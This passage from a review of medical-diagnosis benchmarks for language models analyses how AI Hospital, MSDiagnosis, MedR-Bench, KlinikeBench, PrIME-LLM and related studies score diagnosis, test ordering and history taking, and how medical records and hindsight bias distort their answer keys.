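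The people who scored a sample of 50 reports followed a stricter rule than the one in GPT-4's instructions. Disease names had to match, and a guess or a vague answer earned very few points, so "soft tissue infection" would probably have scored close to zero. The diagnosis scores they gave were still within four points of GPT-4's.

### Patients with several diseases

The figures in the table imply that the average record lists about 3.5 diseases. GPT-4 named 1.52 per case and half were right, so it found about 0.76, which was 21.6% of the recorded diseases. Even if every disease it named had been right, its recall would have been only 43% and its F1 60%.

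F1 is twice the number of correct diseases divided by the combined length of the model's list and the reference list. Adding a guess raises it if the chance that the guess is right is more than half the current F1. For GPT-4, with an F1 of 30%, adding any disease with more than a 15% chance of being right would have raised the score. A doctor would not give a final diagnosis that is 85% likely to be wrong, so a model that scores well may be over-diagnosing. Wenxin-4 named one more disease per case than GPT-4 but found almost the same number of correct ones, so its F1 was lower.

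CliBench's patients have far more diseases, up to 39 in one admission. Ma and colleagues found that the models listed about the same number of diagnoses regardless of how complicated the patient was. So as the number of billed diagnoses rose, recall fell, while precision improved because almost any guess had more chances to match. Hou and colleagues also found lower scores for patients with more diseases, with an F1 of 32.5% for those with up to five and 26.5% for those with five to ten.

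Sarvari and Al-fagih (2025), in *Rapidly Benchmarking Large Language Models for Diagnosing Comorbid Patients*, used 1,000 admissions from the same hospital database as CliBench. They report recall, which they call the hit rate, but not precision. They argue that a bill doesn't list every condition a patient has, so a well-reasoned diagnosis may be right even if it is not on the bill. A language model acting as judge first removed the billed diagnoses that nobody could have inferred from the data, such as an irregular heartbeat when there was no heart tracing. It also accepted a related disease if the data could not distinguish it from the billed one.

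Gemini 2.5 Flash reached a hit rate of 97.4%. Two of the three prompts asked the models to suggest as many diagnoses as possible and then to add more complex diseases. Only the output length limited the list, so a model could name dozens. Sarvari and Al-fagih, who work for the medical AI company Rhazes AI, have a fair argument against scoring precision, but without it a high hit rate may mean that the model named almost everything. A doctor given such a list would still have to work out which diseases the patient has.

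A model can earn part of its score by copying the patient's earlier diagnoses. CliBench gives models these diagnoses because many of them still apply, and Sarvari and Al-fagih ask for previously diagnosed conditions in their prompts. A test of diagnosis would be better if it scored new diseases separately.

### Marking conclusions along the way

Some benchmarks score the diagnosis a model gives before it has all the evidence. MSDiagnosis contains 2,225 records from 12 departments, taken from the same Chinese website as AI Hospital's. The model first reads the admission record, including the examination and test results, and gives a primary diagnosis, then lists the differential diagnosis. Finally, it reads what happened during the hospital stay and gives a final diagnosis. The final diagnosis differs from the primary one in 1,065 records, or 48%.

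In one published case, a 14-year-old boy broke his left collarbone in a fall. The primary diagnosis is the fracture, and the final diagnosis adds an allergic reaction because he developed hives during the anaesthetic. No doctor could have predicted the reaction at admission, so the final score partly measures whether the model picks up new events from the hospital notes. The reference differential diagnosis lists only a pathological fracture, a break in a bone weakened by disease, so a model that suggested a dislocated joint instead would have scored zero.

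This is probably a large part of why scores for differential diagnosis are low. Hou and colleagues compared systems on 445 test cases, and the best F1 was 38.8% for the primary diagnosis, 13.8% for the differential and 34.3% for the final diagnosis, each from a different system. The models are from 2024 or earlier. The only human comparison is one college student, who answered 100 cases and scored 95.3% on the final diagnosis. One student's results are not enough to set a standard for physicians.

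The models did worst when the diagnosis had to change. In records where it stayed the same, F1 was 38.1% for the primary diagnosis and 39.3% for the final one. Where it changed, F1 fell from 24.0% for the primary diagnosis to 18.1% for the final one, even though the model had read the hospital notes by then. When Hou and colleagues didn't ask for a primary diagnosis first, the final score rose to 44.5% for unchanged diagnoses and 21.2% for changed ones. They suggest that early mistakes had affected the later answers. Some of the difference may be chance, because leaving out the differential question changed the primary diagnosis score by 2.7 points, even though the model answers the primary question first.

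Wang and colleagues used a simpler design with 56 published Chinese cases. Half the patients had chronic obstructive pulmonary disease (COPD), a common lung disease, and half had relapsing polychondritis, a rare disease in which the immune system attacks cartilage. Four Chinese models first read the patient's history and ranked possible diagnoses. They then received the physical examination and laboratory results and gave a final diagnosis. The table shows the number of correct answers out of 28.

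| Disease and measure | DeepSeek-V3 | Doubao 1.5 | Kimi K1.5 | Leftdoctor GPT 3.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| COPD, first choice after the history | 25 | 23 | 25 | 25 |
| COPD, in the top three after the history | 25 | 23 | 25 | 25 |
| COPD, final diagnosis | 26 | 25 | 26 | 23 |
| Polychondritis, first choice after the history | 9 | 10 | 3 | 2 |
| Polychondritis, in the top three after the history | 12 | 12 | 5 | 4 |
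| Polychondritis, final diagnosis | 20 | 22 | 7 | 8 |

For COPD, the models either put the disease first or left it off the list, and the later findings made little difference. For polychondritis, DeepSeek and Doubao more than doubled their correct answers once they had the findings, while Kimi and Leftdoctor still missed about three-quarters of the cases. Scoring only the final diagnosis would not have shown that DeepSeek and Doubao usually hadn't considered the disease at first. In a real consultation, a doctor who hasn't thought of polychondritis may not order the tests that point to it.

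Mean reciprocal rank combines the first two rows for each disease. DeepSeek's 0.37 for polychondritis is consistent with nine first places, two second places and one third place, since (9 × 1 + 2 × 1/2 + 1 × 1/3)/28 ≈ 0.37.

The experiment cannot show that models are worse at rare diseases in general, since it has only one rare disease and one common one. It also doesn't include patients who seem to have COPD but don't, so a model that diagnosed COPD in every breathless older patient would score very well on those 28 cases.

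Wang and colleagues also classified the errors behind the wrong final diagnoses. For polychondritis, they identified 61 errors in 55 wrong diagnoses. The most common error, 21 of the 61, was ignoring negative evidence, such as a normal test result that counted against the model's answer. In the 12 wrong COPD diagnoses, the models usually overlooked a specific clue in the case.

MedConsultBench tries to score this kind of reasoning directly. A language model grades the explanation for each diagnosis on whether it covers the main findings, uses negative findings correctly, makes medical sense and expresses a suitable degree of certainty. Qiao and colleagues report this score for three models, with 0.79 for Gemini 3 Pro, 0.75 for GPT-5.1 at high reasoning effort and 0.65 for Qwen3-32B.

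The benchmark also counts the turns between when the doctor agent has all the facts needed for a disease and when it first gives that disease a probability of at least 15%. This delay averaged between 0.15 and 0.24 turns for the same three models. But the delay has no starting point if an agent never collects all the facts, and even the best interviewer found at most 81% of them on average.

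## How errors carry over between stages and how stage scores are combined

A single mistake early in a consultation can lower several scores. Suppose a patient has gallstones and the doctor agent never asks whether the pain comes on after fatty meals. It therefore doesn't consider gallstones or order an abdominal ultrasound, and it diagnoses indigestion. The missing question lowers its scores for symptoms, examinations and diagnosis. Another agent might ask the question and order the ultrasound but misread the result. Its diagnosis would also be wrong, but its developers would need to fix how it interprets results rather than how it questions patients.

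### Separating missing information from bad judgement

The full-information condition helps to tell these two agents apart. Suppose an agent diagnoses 50 of 100 patients correctly in consultation and 80 of them from the complete file. It had everything it needed for the 20 it got wrong from the file, so those are errors of judgement. The other 30 are the price of having to gather the information itself. (This is a net figure, since an agent may also get a few patients right in consultation and wrong from the file.)

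Dividing the 30 between missed questions and missed tests requires a third condition, in which the agent receives the patient's history but still has to order the tests. AI Hospital has only two conditions, the consultation and the complete file. MedR-Bench gives the agent the history and physical examination at the start, so it measures only the effect of missed tests.

The table shows how GPT-4 did in AI Hospital's two conditions.

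| Measure | Consultation | Complete file | Consultation as a share of complete file |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosis, graded | 29.4 | 58.9 | 49.9% |
| Reasons for the diagnosis, graded | 30.8 | 66.6 | 46.2% |
| Treatment plan, graded | 26.9 | 53.2 | 50.7% |
| Diagnosis, F1 | 30.3 | 46.9 | 64.5% |
| Diagnosis, precision | 50.3 | 59.0 | 85.2% |
| Diagnosis, recall | 21.6 | 38.9 | 55.6% |

Fan and colleagues write that GPT-4's scores for diagnosis, reasoning and treatment in consultation are below 50% of its scores with the complete file. This is true for reasoning, barely true for diagnosis and false for treatment. The F1 score in consultation is nearly two-thirds of the score with the complete file. Chance could easily move the diagnosis and treatment figures to the other side of 50%.

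The percentage also depends on where the scale starts. On the original scale from 1 to 4, GPT-4's average diagnosis grade was 1.88 in consultation and 2.77 with the file, a ratio of 68%. If the same scale ran from 0 to 3, the ratio would be about 50%. It is safer to say that GPT-4's average grade was about 0.9 points lower when it had to gather the information itself.

Fan and colleagues extend the 50% claim to the other models, but only GPT-4 received the complete file. Baichuan-13B's diagnosis score of 19.5 is a third of GPT-4's 58.9, and some of that gap must exist because Baichuan-13B is a weaker model. It would probably have scored well below 58.9 even with the complete file.

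In consultation, GPT-4 fell 70.6 points short of a perfect diagnosis score. With the complete file it was still 41.1 points short, so information it failed to gather explains 29.5 points, or 42% of the shortfall. The rest comes from bad judgement and from recorded diseases that a reader could not have inferred from the file.

In the F1 results, GPT-4 named 1.52 diseases per case in consultation and 2.30 with the file. The number of correct ones rose from about 0.76 to 1.36, so about three-quarters of the extra diseases were right. Many of the diseases it missed in consultation were probably secondary conditions, such as high blood pressure, that show up in a medical history or a blood test but have little to do with the patient's complaint.

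### The causes of GPT-4's worst diagnoses

Physicians reviewed the 219 consultations in which GPT-4's diagnosis received the lowest grade, and assigned each a cause:

- In 99 cases (45%), GPT-4 had not recommended a necessary examination.
- In 52 cases (24%), it had ignored a possible link between symptoms, as when it saw the swollen feet and missed the diabetes.
- In 68 cases (31%), it had fairly complete information and still reached the wrong conclusion.

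Like the scores, the review indicates that both gathering and judgement matter, but the boundaries between its categories are unclear. The physicians counted the missed gallstones as a missing examination, although GPT-4 may have skipped the ultrasound because it never connected the symptoms with gallstones. They could equally have counted the missed diabetes as a missing blood sugar test. Failures to gather information account for 45% of the bad diagnoses if they include only the 99 cases, and 69% if they also include the 52 cases.

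A reviewer who sees that a test is missing also can't be sure the result would have changed GPT-4's answer. Giving GPT-4 the missing result and asking again could show whether it would. The 219 cases are the worst ones, so the review provides little evidence about diagnoses that were partly right.

### Why the regression doesn't show cause

Fan and colleagues also tried to show that better information leads to better diagnoses. They plotted the diagnosis scores against the symptom and examination scores and fitted straight lines, which slope upwards. The eleven points in each plot are the seven single models, three teams of models, and GPT-4 with the complete file.

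The correlation between the examination score and the graded diagnosis, calculated from the published averages, is 0.95, but it depends heavily on one point. GPT-4 with the complete file scored 100 on examination because Fan and colleagues gave it the results, and it accounts for about three-quarters of the variation in examination scores. Among the seven single models, the correlation is 0.79.

That is still high, but a model that knows more medicine will ask better questions, order better tests and interpret the results better. The scores would then rise together even if the extra information made no difference to the diagnosis. Some of the comparisons do suggest that knowledge matters separately:

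- GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had almost the same examination score and similar symptom scores, but GPT-4 scored 5.5 points higher on diagnosis.
- In internal medicine, GPT-3.5 collected more than GPT-4, with an average of 47.4 against 44.1 for symptoms and examinations. On the three diagnosis and treatment sections it averaged 20.3 against GPT-4's 27.6.

The team results don't settle the matter either, because team members both pooled their findings and discussed the diagnosis. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 together scored 38.1 on diagnosis when a moderator pointed out their disagreements and 35.6 without a moderator, although their examination score barely changed (43.6 with the moderator and 43.0 without).

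Each kind of information has three plots, for the diagnosis, the reasons and the treatment, but these are not independent evidence. Under the Chinese instructions for the judge, if the diagnosis is wrong, the reasons and the treatment plan must also agree poorly with the expert's, so all three scores fall. The published English translation omits this rule.

A better experiment would hold the model fixed and vary the information, for example by giving GPT-4 a quarter, half and three-quarters of the test results. The comparison between consultation and complete file is the simplest version of this experiment and is much stronger evidence than the regression.

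### Diagnosis with some or all of the tests

In MedR-Bench, Qiu and colleagues had each model diagnose the same 957 cases after one round of test orders, after up to five rounds, and with all the test results from the case report. The table shows the percentage of correct diagnoses.

| Model | One round | Several rounds | All results |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1 | 71.8 | 76.2 | 89.8 |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash Thinking | 68.6 | 68.8 | 86.8 |
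| Baichuan-M1 | 66.8 | 61.2 | 84.4 |
| o3-mini | 65.0 | 67.2 | 83.9 |
| Qwen-QwQ | 63.7 | 74.7 | 85.1 |

When given all the test results, the MedR-Bench models misdiagnosed 10% to 16% of the cases. When they had only one round of test orders, their accuracy was 18 to 21 percentage points lower, so missed tests account for between 53% and 64% of the errors in that condition. This is a larger share than in AI Hospital, probably because the MedR-Bench models are newer and better at interpretation, and because a published case report often contains the one test that settles the diagnosis.

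The models ordered fewer than half of the tests in the reports, but most of their diagnoses were right. Evidently, many of the tests they missed were not needed to find the disease, or the patient's history already pointed to it, so a recall of 40% is much less alarming than it sounds.

Changes in the examination score were also a poor predictor of changes in diagnostic accuracy. Extra rounds raised Qwen-QwQ's recall by less than a point and its diagnostic accuracy by 11 points. DeepSeek-R1's recall fell by three points while its accuracy rose by four. Qiu and colleagues suggest that the models gained from analysing the results again in each round. Baichuan-M1's accuracy fell by 5.5 points, possibly because it is a small model and struggles with long conversations.

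Most of the models also reasoned less accurately when test results were missing. Qiu and colleagues broke each model's explanation into steps and had GPT-4o check every useful step against medical sources found online. For o3-mini, 94.9% of the steps were factually correct when it had all the test results, but only 83.2% were correct after one round of ordering tests. Gemini fell from 98.2% to 87.2%, and DeepSeek-R1 and Baichuan-M1 each fell by about eight points. When a model lacks a result, it seems to fill the gap with false claims. Qwen-QwQ was the exception, rising from 84.0% to 88.1%.

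### Errors that come from the conversation

Some models fail for a reason other than missing a fact or poor medical judgement. In KlinikeBench, Fang and colleagues compared diagnosis in conversation with diagnosis from a written intake summary.

| Model | Intake summary | Conversation | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 67.3% | 80.2% | +12.9 |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 65.2% | 73.9% | +8.7 |
| DeepSeek-v4-flash | 64.2% | 18.0% | −46.2 |
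| DeepSeek-v4-pro | 63.9% | 29.4% | −34.5 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 49.0% | 51.4% | +2.4 |

Four of the five models scored within four points of each other when they read the summary, and up to 62 points apart in conversation. Missed questions can't explain DeepSeek-v4-pro's drop in conversation, because it raised more of the must-ask topics than GPT-5.4 did. Fang and colleagues note that the conversation also tests whether a model can control a dialogue. The model has to issue commands in the right format and record a diagnosis before it runs out of steps. A model that handles this badly gets a low diagnosis score that has little to do with its medical knowledge.

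Models also lose accuracy by answering too soon. *Benchmarking Multi-turn Medical Diagnosis* (Fang, Chen and colleagues, 2026; not the KlinikeBench group) isolated this problem by dividing 1,035 complete cases into pieces and giving models every piece in turn, so they had no information to gather. Asking for the diagnosis in a later turn raised accuracy at the first answer by up to 62.6%. Saving the most telling findings for later turns avoided a drop in accuracy of up to 23.3% from premature answers. These results fit those of MSDiagnosis, where models gave better final diagnoses when they were not first asked for a primary diagnosis.

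Early answers also weaken the relationship between symptom score and diagnostic accuracy. In *MedRoundsQA*, the medical model HuatuoGPT covered 37% of the information slots in the case, the most of any model, but stopped early in 96% of its interviews and diagnosed 36% of the cases correctly. Kimi-K2.5 covered only 14% of the slots but had the best accuracy, 42%. It may have chosen its few questions well or may be better at guessing from little information, and it is impossible to tell which from its symptom score.

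### A pass that requires every stage

Since the stage scores can disagree so much, many benchmarks also publish a single overall score. KlinikeBench has the strictest one. For each case, it asks four yes-or-no questions and records a 1 for yes and a 0 for no:

- D: is the diagnosis right?
- W: did the agent use every required tool?
- A: did it meet the conditions that clinicians set on particular actions, such as which test to order?
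- M: did it raise every must-ask topic?

The score for the case is the product

s = D × W × A × M

which is 1 if all four are 1 and 0 otherwise. The strict pass rate is the average of s over the 333 cases. In the encounter with five of eight required tools, the agent also got the diagnosis wrong and raised only 67% of the must-ask topics, so s is 0. It would still be 0 if the diagnosis had been right.

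A strict pass rate can't be higher than the lowest of its four parts. The table shows how this affects six models.

| Model | Right diagnosis | All required tools | Must-ask coverage | Strict pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 90.7% | 44.1% | 89.9% | 29.4% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 89.2% | 27.9% | 85.5% | 16.8% |
| GPT-5.6-terra | 84.7% | 19.5% | 85.6% | 8.4% |
| GPT-5.3-codex | 84.4% | 8.7% | 78.3% | 3.6% |
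| GPT-5.4 | 80.2% | 53.2% | 73.5% | 23.4% |
| Kimi-K2.6 | 77.2% | 48.7% | 84.7% | 23.4% |

Claude Opus 5 had the highest pass rate of all 31 models, just ahead of Claude Opus 5.5 (28.8%). With one attempt at each of 333 cases, the standard error is about 2.5 points, so the difference between the two is too small to rank them. The average over all models was 73.6% for diagnosis and 13.4% for the strict pass rate.

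A rough calculation shows where the 29.4% comes from. The median case has four must-ask topics. If Claude Opus 5 raises each one with a probability of 89.9%, it raises all four in 0.899⁴ = 65% of cases. Multiplying by the other two known parts gives 0.907 × 0.441 × 0.65 = 26%. The actual 29.4% is slightly higher, even though the calculation leaves out the conditions on actions, so the model's successes must be concentrated in the easier cases. Most of the fall from 90.7% comes from the required tools.

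The strict pass rate also changes how the models rank. Claude Opus 4.8 scored nine points higher than GPT-5.4 on diagnostic accuracy but passed fewer cases, because it completed the required tools about half as often. A hospital would prefer Claude Opus 4.8 for suggesting diagnoses but might prefer GPT-5.4 for running the whole consultation.

### Is a right diagnosis with missing steps a failure?

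Claude Opus 5 diagnosed about 302 cases correctly but passed about 98 of them. In the other 204 or so, it left something out, and whether these are failures depends on what it left out.

Some of the required steps, such as prescriptions and hospital admissions, don't contribute to the diagnosis. An agent that recognises a dangerous heart rhythm but doesn't admit the patient has left out care the patient needs, rather than taken a shortcut.

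Questions about red flags are harder to judge. In the invented migraine case, the doctor agent never asked whether the headache came on suddenly, yet its diagnosis was right. If one in 100 such patients has a bleed, an agent that skips this question will be right about 99 of them and send home one who may die. A benchmark will rarely include such a patient. KlinikeBench's cases mostly follow a disease's typical findings, so shortcuts should work better there than in a clinic. Diagnostic accuracy is therefore a poor way to detect dangerous habits, which is the best argument for scoring the steps separately.

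The argument is weaker for tests that only confirm what the agent already knows. An experienced doctor may reasonably skip such a test, and the list reflects the judgement of the clinician who wrote the case. Since most laboratory orders in KlinikeBench return no new measurement, an agent that skips one usually loses no information. The benchmark doesn't distinguish reasonable omissions from careless ones, and an agent that orders the test but ignores the result gets the same credit as one that uses it.

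One way to settle such disputes would be to write a second version of each case in which the skipped step changes the diagnosis. An agent that skips the step in both versions has a bad habit, but skipping it only when earlier answers have made it unnecessary is a legitimate shortcut.

A strict pass doesn't guarantee a good consultation. After training, Qwen3-4B passed a case of a dangerous heart rhythm despite its garbled statements. When it ran out of steps, it recorded a broad diagnosis with high confidence. GPT-6-astra also passed the case, but it recorded a specific diagnosis with low confidence.

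MedConsultBench measures the same problem by adding requirements one group at a time. Gemini 3 Pro's average fell from 0.76 on a static test to 0.64 once Qiao and colleagues added the consultation process, and to 0.52 with the full set of requirements. GPT-5.1 at high reasoning effort fell from 0.70 to 0.43, and Qwen3-32B from 0.55 to 0.21. The full set also covers drug safety and the patient's follow-up questions, so a large part of the drop is unrelated to diagnosis.

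### Weights and averages

Partial credit gives a very different impression of the same behaviour. When Fang and colleagues trained a model on KlinikeBench, one of their rewards was

r = (2D + W + A + H) / 5

where H is the share of must-ask topics that the agent raised. Claude Opus 5's average on this scale would be between 63% and 83%, depending on how often it met the conditions on actions. Its strict pass rate was 29.4%.

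An average also weights its parts, even when nobody chose the weights deliberately. AI Hospital's overall score is the plain average of its five report sections, three of which (diagnosis, reasons and treatment) depend on the diagnosis. A wrong diagnosis therefore affects 60% of the score. The symptom and examination sections can still change how the models rank. In surgery, Wenxin-4 scores higher overall than GPT-4 (40.2 and 39.4), although GPT-4 scores slightly higher on the three sections that depend on the diagnosis. In MedConsultBench, five of the 12 measures in the overall score concern history taking and only two concern diagnosis. Qiao and colleagues warn against choosing a system by the overall score alone.

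### PrIME-LLM's polygon

Rao, Esmail and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Model Performance and Clinical Reasoning Tasks*, propose a composite score meant to reward balanced skills. They tested 21 models on 29 published teaching cases from the MSD Manual, a medical reference work. Each case moves through questions on differential diagnosis, testing, final diagnosis and management, along with some miscellaneous ones. The model gets the next piece of the case regardless of its earlier answers, so it still sees the result of a test it missed. Every model went through each case three times, and medical students marked the answers.

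The PrIME-LLM score is based on a radar chart of the model's accuracy, with five axes, one for each kind of question. Joining the points on the axes makes a polygon, and the score is the polygon's area divided by the area for a perfect model. Mass General Brigham, the hospital group where several of the researchers work, explains that an ordinary average can hide a weakness.

The polygon consists of five triangles, each between two neighbouring axes. A triangle with sides a and b has the area ½ × a × b × sin 72°. The constants cancel when we divide by the perfect polygon, which leaves

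score = (ab + bc + cd + de + ea) / 5

Only accuracies on neighbouring axes are multiplied, so the order of the axes matters. The table compares three invented models, each with an average accuracy of 80%, under four rules for combining stage scores.

| Rule | 80% on all five | 50% on two neighbouring axes, 100% on the rest | 50% on two separated axes, 100% on the rest |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average | 80% | 80% | 80% |
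| Polygon area | 64% | 65% | 60% |
| Geometric mean | 80% | 76% | 76% |
| Lowest accuracy | 80% | 50% | 50% |

Moving one weak skill to another axis lowers the polygon score from 65% to 60%. The model with two weak skills on adjacent axes also scores higher than the balanced model, the opposite of what Rao and colleagues intended. The geometric mean (the fifth root of the product of the five accuracies) penalises imbalance and doesn't depend on the order of the axes.

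With realistic figures, however, the order of the axes hardly matters. Rao and colleagues estimate that, compared with testing, accuracy was 8 points lower on differential diagnosis, 5 points higher on management, 8 points higher on miscellaneous questions and 13 points higher on final diagnosis. If accuracy on testing is 80%, the five accuracies average 83.6%. The polygon score is then between 69.5% and 70.0% for every order of the axes, and the square of the average is 69.9%. For such models, the polygon score is nearly the same as the squared average.

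This also explains most of the advantage Rao and colleagues claim for their score. Overall accuracy ranged only from 0.81 to 0.90, while PrIME-LLM scores ranged from 0.64 (Gemini 1.5 Flash) to 0.78 (Grok 4). They take this as evidence that the polygon reveals differences that accuracy obscures. But squaring 0.81 and 0.90 gives 0.66 and 0.81, about the same spread as the PrIME-LLM scores. The two measures also rank the models almost identically, with a rank correlation of 0.98.

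### The gap between differential and final diagnosis

The separate scores in the same study are more informative than the composite. The models were about 21 points more accurate on final diagnosis than on differential diagnosis. The gap looks larger in the failure rate, the share of questions a model didn't answer completely correctly. This rate was often above 80% for differential diagnosis, and HealthDay (2026), a medical news service, reports that it was below 40% for final diagnosis.

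Rao and colleagues conclude that language models settle on one answer too early, whereas physicians keep several possibilities open, but their experiment doesn't establish this. The model gives its differential early in the case, when it has less information, so some of the gap is the drop that other benchmarks also find when models have partial rather than full information. They also didn't test any physicians, who would probably find the differential harder too.

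The marking adds to the gap because the model must select all the right options, and a differential usually has several while a final diagnosis has one. Suppose a differential question has eight options and the model judges each one correctly 82% of the time, independently of the others. It will get all eight right in 0.82⁸ = 20% of questions and fail the other 80%, even though most of its individual judgements are correct.

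The models also ran without their optional reasoning modes, and the newest ones tested, such as Gemini 3.0 Pro and Claude 4.5 Opus, have since been replaced. The gap may well be smaller in current systems.

### Do the skills improve together?

If the stages tested one underlying ability, training that improved one score should improve the others about equally. Fang and colleagues' training of Qwen3-4B can be used to test this on 50 new KlinikeBench cases. They first trained the model to imitate successful consultations by larger models, then used reinforcement learning on the training cases. They rewarded one version only for the right diagnosis and another for the weighted combination of all four parts.

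| Stage of training | Right diagnosis | All required tools | Must-ask coverage | Strict pass rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | 26% | 3% | 39.7% | 0% |
| After imitation | 39% | 33% | 77.5% | 8% |
| Then rewarded for diagnosis | 44% | 32% | 76.8% | 10% |
| Then rewarded for all four parts | 42% | 32% | 73.1% | 6% |

Imitation improved all the skills, raising must-ask coverage by 38 points and the use of required tools by 30, but diagnosis by only 13. Routines such as asking about allergies or ordering a blood test carry over from one case to the next. Diagnosis depends more on knowing the particular disease, and 42 of the 50 test cases had a diagnosis that didn't appear in the training cases.

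The diagnosis score then rose from 39% to 44% with the reward for diagnosis, and nothing else seemed to improve. One would expect this if the skills were separate, but the rise is two or three cases out of 50, and Fang and colleagues don't claim that the rewards helped. Even the reward that included must-ask topics left coverage slightly lower than before. The much firmer result for imitation shows that the skills can improve at different rates, but not that they are independent, since the model practised all of them at once.

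## Medical records as the physician standard

Every score so far compares a model with an answer key, so a model can lose marks because the key is wrong. In AI Hospital the key is a patient's medical record, and in MedR-Bench it is a published case report. Doctors write records so that they and their colleagues can treat the patient, and hospitals use them for billing. Neither purpose requires a full account of how the doctor reached the diagnosis.

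### What a record holds for each stage

In an invented case, a 60-year-old man comes to a small hospital with chest pain. The doctor asks whether the pain spreads to his arm, and it does. She also asks whether he has taken a long flight recently, which can cause a blood clot in the lung. He hasn't, and she doesn't write this down. She orders an ECG and a troponin test. She adds a chest X-ray because every admitted patient gets one, and a CT scan because a patient recently sued a colleague over a missed clot. The next day a second troponin test is higher, and an image of the heart's arteries shows a blockage. The discharge summary lists a heart attack.

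For symptom collection, this record is a fair list of what there was to find. The arm pain is a fact about the patient that any careful doctor could discover. But the record contains only the answers the doctor thought worth keeping, not her questions. Scoring against it gives a doctor agent no credit for asking about flights and no penalty for never considering a clot. The record also doesn't show whether the patient mentioned his arm himself or only when she asked.

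The record is weakest as a standard for examinations. Its list of tests is accurate because each test leaves a result, but each order is one doctor's decision, and the reason for it seldom appears in the record. In the answer key, the routine X-ray and the CT scan, ordered partly for legal protection, have the same status as the ECG. If the hospital had not owned a CT scanner, the scan would be missing from the key even if the patient had needed it. A score based on this list measures how closely the agent's choices match those of one doctor in one hospital, including any unnecessary tests.

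The record is strongest as a standard for the diagnosis, because later events can confirm it, as the image of the arteries did here. But the doctor settled the diagnosis on the second day, with evidence that an agent limited to the first few hours can't have. In MSDiagnosis, the final diagnosis differed from the admission diagnosis in 48% of records. For many complaints, such as most back pain, no test ever confirms the diagnosis, so the record contains only the doctor's opinion.

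### AI Hospital's check of its records

Fan and colleagues hired hospital doctors to review 50 of their 506 records, five from each of the ten most common subspecialties. Each doctor reviewed records from their own specialty and marked the diagnosis, the reasons for it and the treatment as "fundamentally correct" or "obviously incorrect". A record passed if all three were marked correct, and 47 of the 50 (94%) passed.

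With a sample of 50, the true share of correct records could plausibly be anywhere from 84% to 98%. The main result would hold even at 84%. GPT-4 fell 41 points short of a perfect diagnosis score when it had the complete file. If 6% of the records were wrong and GPT-4 received no marks on those cases, the errors would explain about 6 of the 41 points. A 16% error rate would explain about 16.

The review did not cover symptom collection or examination recommendation. The form showed the doctor the record and three questions, none about whether the original physician had asked the right questions or ordered the right tests. The answer keys for the symptom and examination scores are therefore unchecked. The rejected records suggest that a check would have found problems. Fan and colleagues describe most of them as controversial rather than plainly wrong, and give the example of a reviewer who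 wanted further examination results before accepting the diagnosis.

The reviewers also saw the recorded diagnosis before judging it, which made it easy to accept if it was plausible. A stricter review would have hidden the diagnosis and asked them to make their own.

### Four versions of the same patient

A record can also make a case too easy, because its author usually knows the diagnosis by the time of writing. This hindsight affects which symptoms authors include and how they describe them. Zhu, Li and Mao (2026), in *Where Does Hindsight Enter Clinical Agent Benchmarks?*, tried to measure its effect with an audit called HindAudit. They used 27,489 emergency admissions, one per patient, from MIMIC-IV, a database of American hospital patients. The cases cover the 50 most frequent groups of diagnoses, excluding injuries and mental illness.

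For each admission they prepared four versions of the case:

1. The complaint: the patient's sex and chief complaint.
2. The arrival information: the patient's sex, what the triage nurse recorded (complaint, vital signs, pain score and urgency), and the patient's allergies, past illnesses and family history.
3. The benchmark summary: an account of the patient's condition before reaching hospital, which a language model wrote from the record. Its instructions came from DiagGym, one of the benchmarks with a trained examiner, and told it to leave out test results, treatment and the diagnosis.
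4. The discharge history: the history section of the summary that a doctor writes when the patient leaves.

Zhu and colleagues illustrate the difference with an invented 68-year-old woman. Her arrival information lists weakness, a fast pulse, low blood pressure, and a history of high blood pressure and arthritis. Her benchmark summary includes two days of black, tarry stools, dizziness on standing, and daily ibuprofen. The summary contains no diagnosis, but black stools are a classic sign of bleeding in the stomach or gut, and ibuprofen is a common cause of such bleeding.

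Four language models then read each version of 1,053 cases and ranked the 50 groups of diagnoses. The table shows the percentage of cases in which the first choice was right. A random guess would be right 2% of the time.

| Model | Complaint | Arrival information | Benchmark summary | Discharge history |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-7B | 23.2 | 23.1 | 37.5 | 42.8 |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 24.5 | 24.4 | 39.3 | 45.1 |
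| Qwen2.5-32B | 25.8 | 27.5 | 40.0 | 46.0 |
| Phi-4 | 27.3 | 26.7 | 41.9 | 47.2 |
| Mean of the four | 25.2 | 25.4 | 39.7 | 45.3 |
| Mean without disease names | 20.1 | 21.4 | 36.1 | 41.7 |
| Mean on 1,091 other patients | 23.5 | 25.0 | 36.2 | 43.1 |

The benchmark summary raised mean accuracy by 14.2 points over the arrival information, and the discharge history raised it by 19.8 points. A fifth model, Llama-3.1-8B, which Zhu and colleagues added later, had the largest gains, at 16.7 and 22.1 points.

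Summaries that name the disease do not seem to explain the accuracy gaps. When Zhu and colleagues deleted all words for the diagnosis from every version, accuracy fell by three to five points for each and the gaps stayed the same (14.8 and 20.3 points). DiagGym's filter checks whether a summary gives away the diagnosis. It rejected 34.6% of all summaries, but 46.9% of those it passed still contained a word for the diagnosis.

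The rest is mostly descriptions of symptoms. A simple word-counting program trained to predict the diagnosis relied most on words such as "melena" (black stools) for bleeding in the gut and "flatus" (passing gas) for a blocked bowel. A doctor who knows that the bowel was blocked will make sure to write that the patient had stopped passing gas. Such a program found the right group in 55.9% of cases when given only the discharge history, while another program given all the real examination results instead found it in 40.0%.

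The gap also varied by disease. The summary helped most with diagnoses that usually need a scan or a procedure to confirm, such as a blocked bowel (48 points) and a stroke caused by a clot (34 points). It didn't help with diagnosis groups that are themselves symptoms, such as headache or nausea and vomiting, where the patient's complaint is already the diagnosis.

The arrival information is a list and the summary is a story, so Zhu and colleagues had a language model rewrite the list as a story. Accuracy rose by only 1.5 points. Changing the wording of the question mattered more, narrowing the 14B model's gap from 14.9 to 10.0 points for the summary and from 20.7 to 7.1 points for the discharge history. The size of the gaps is therefore less certain than their direction.

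### Why the gap is an upper bound on hindsight

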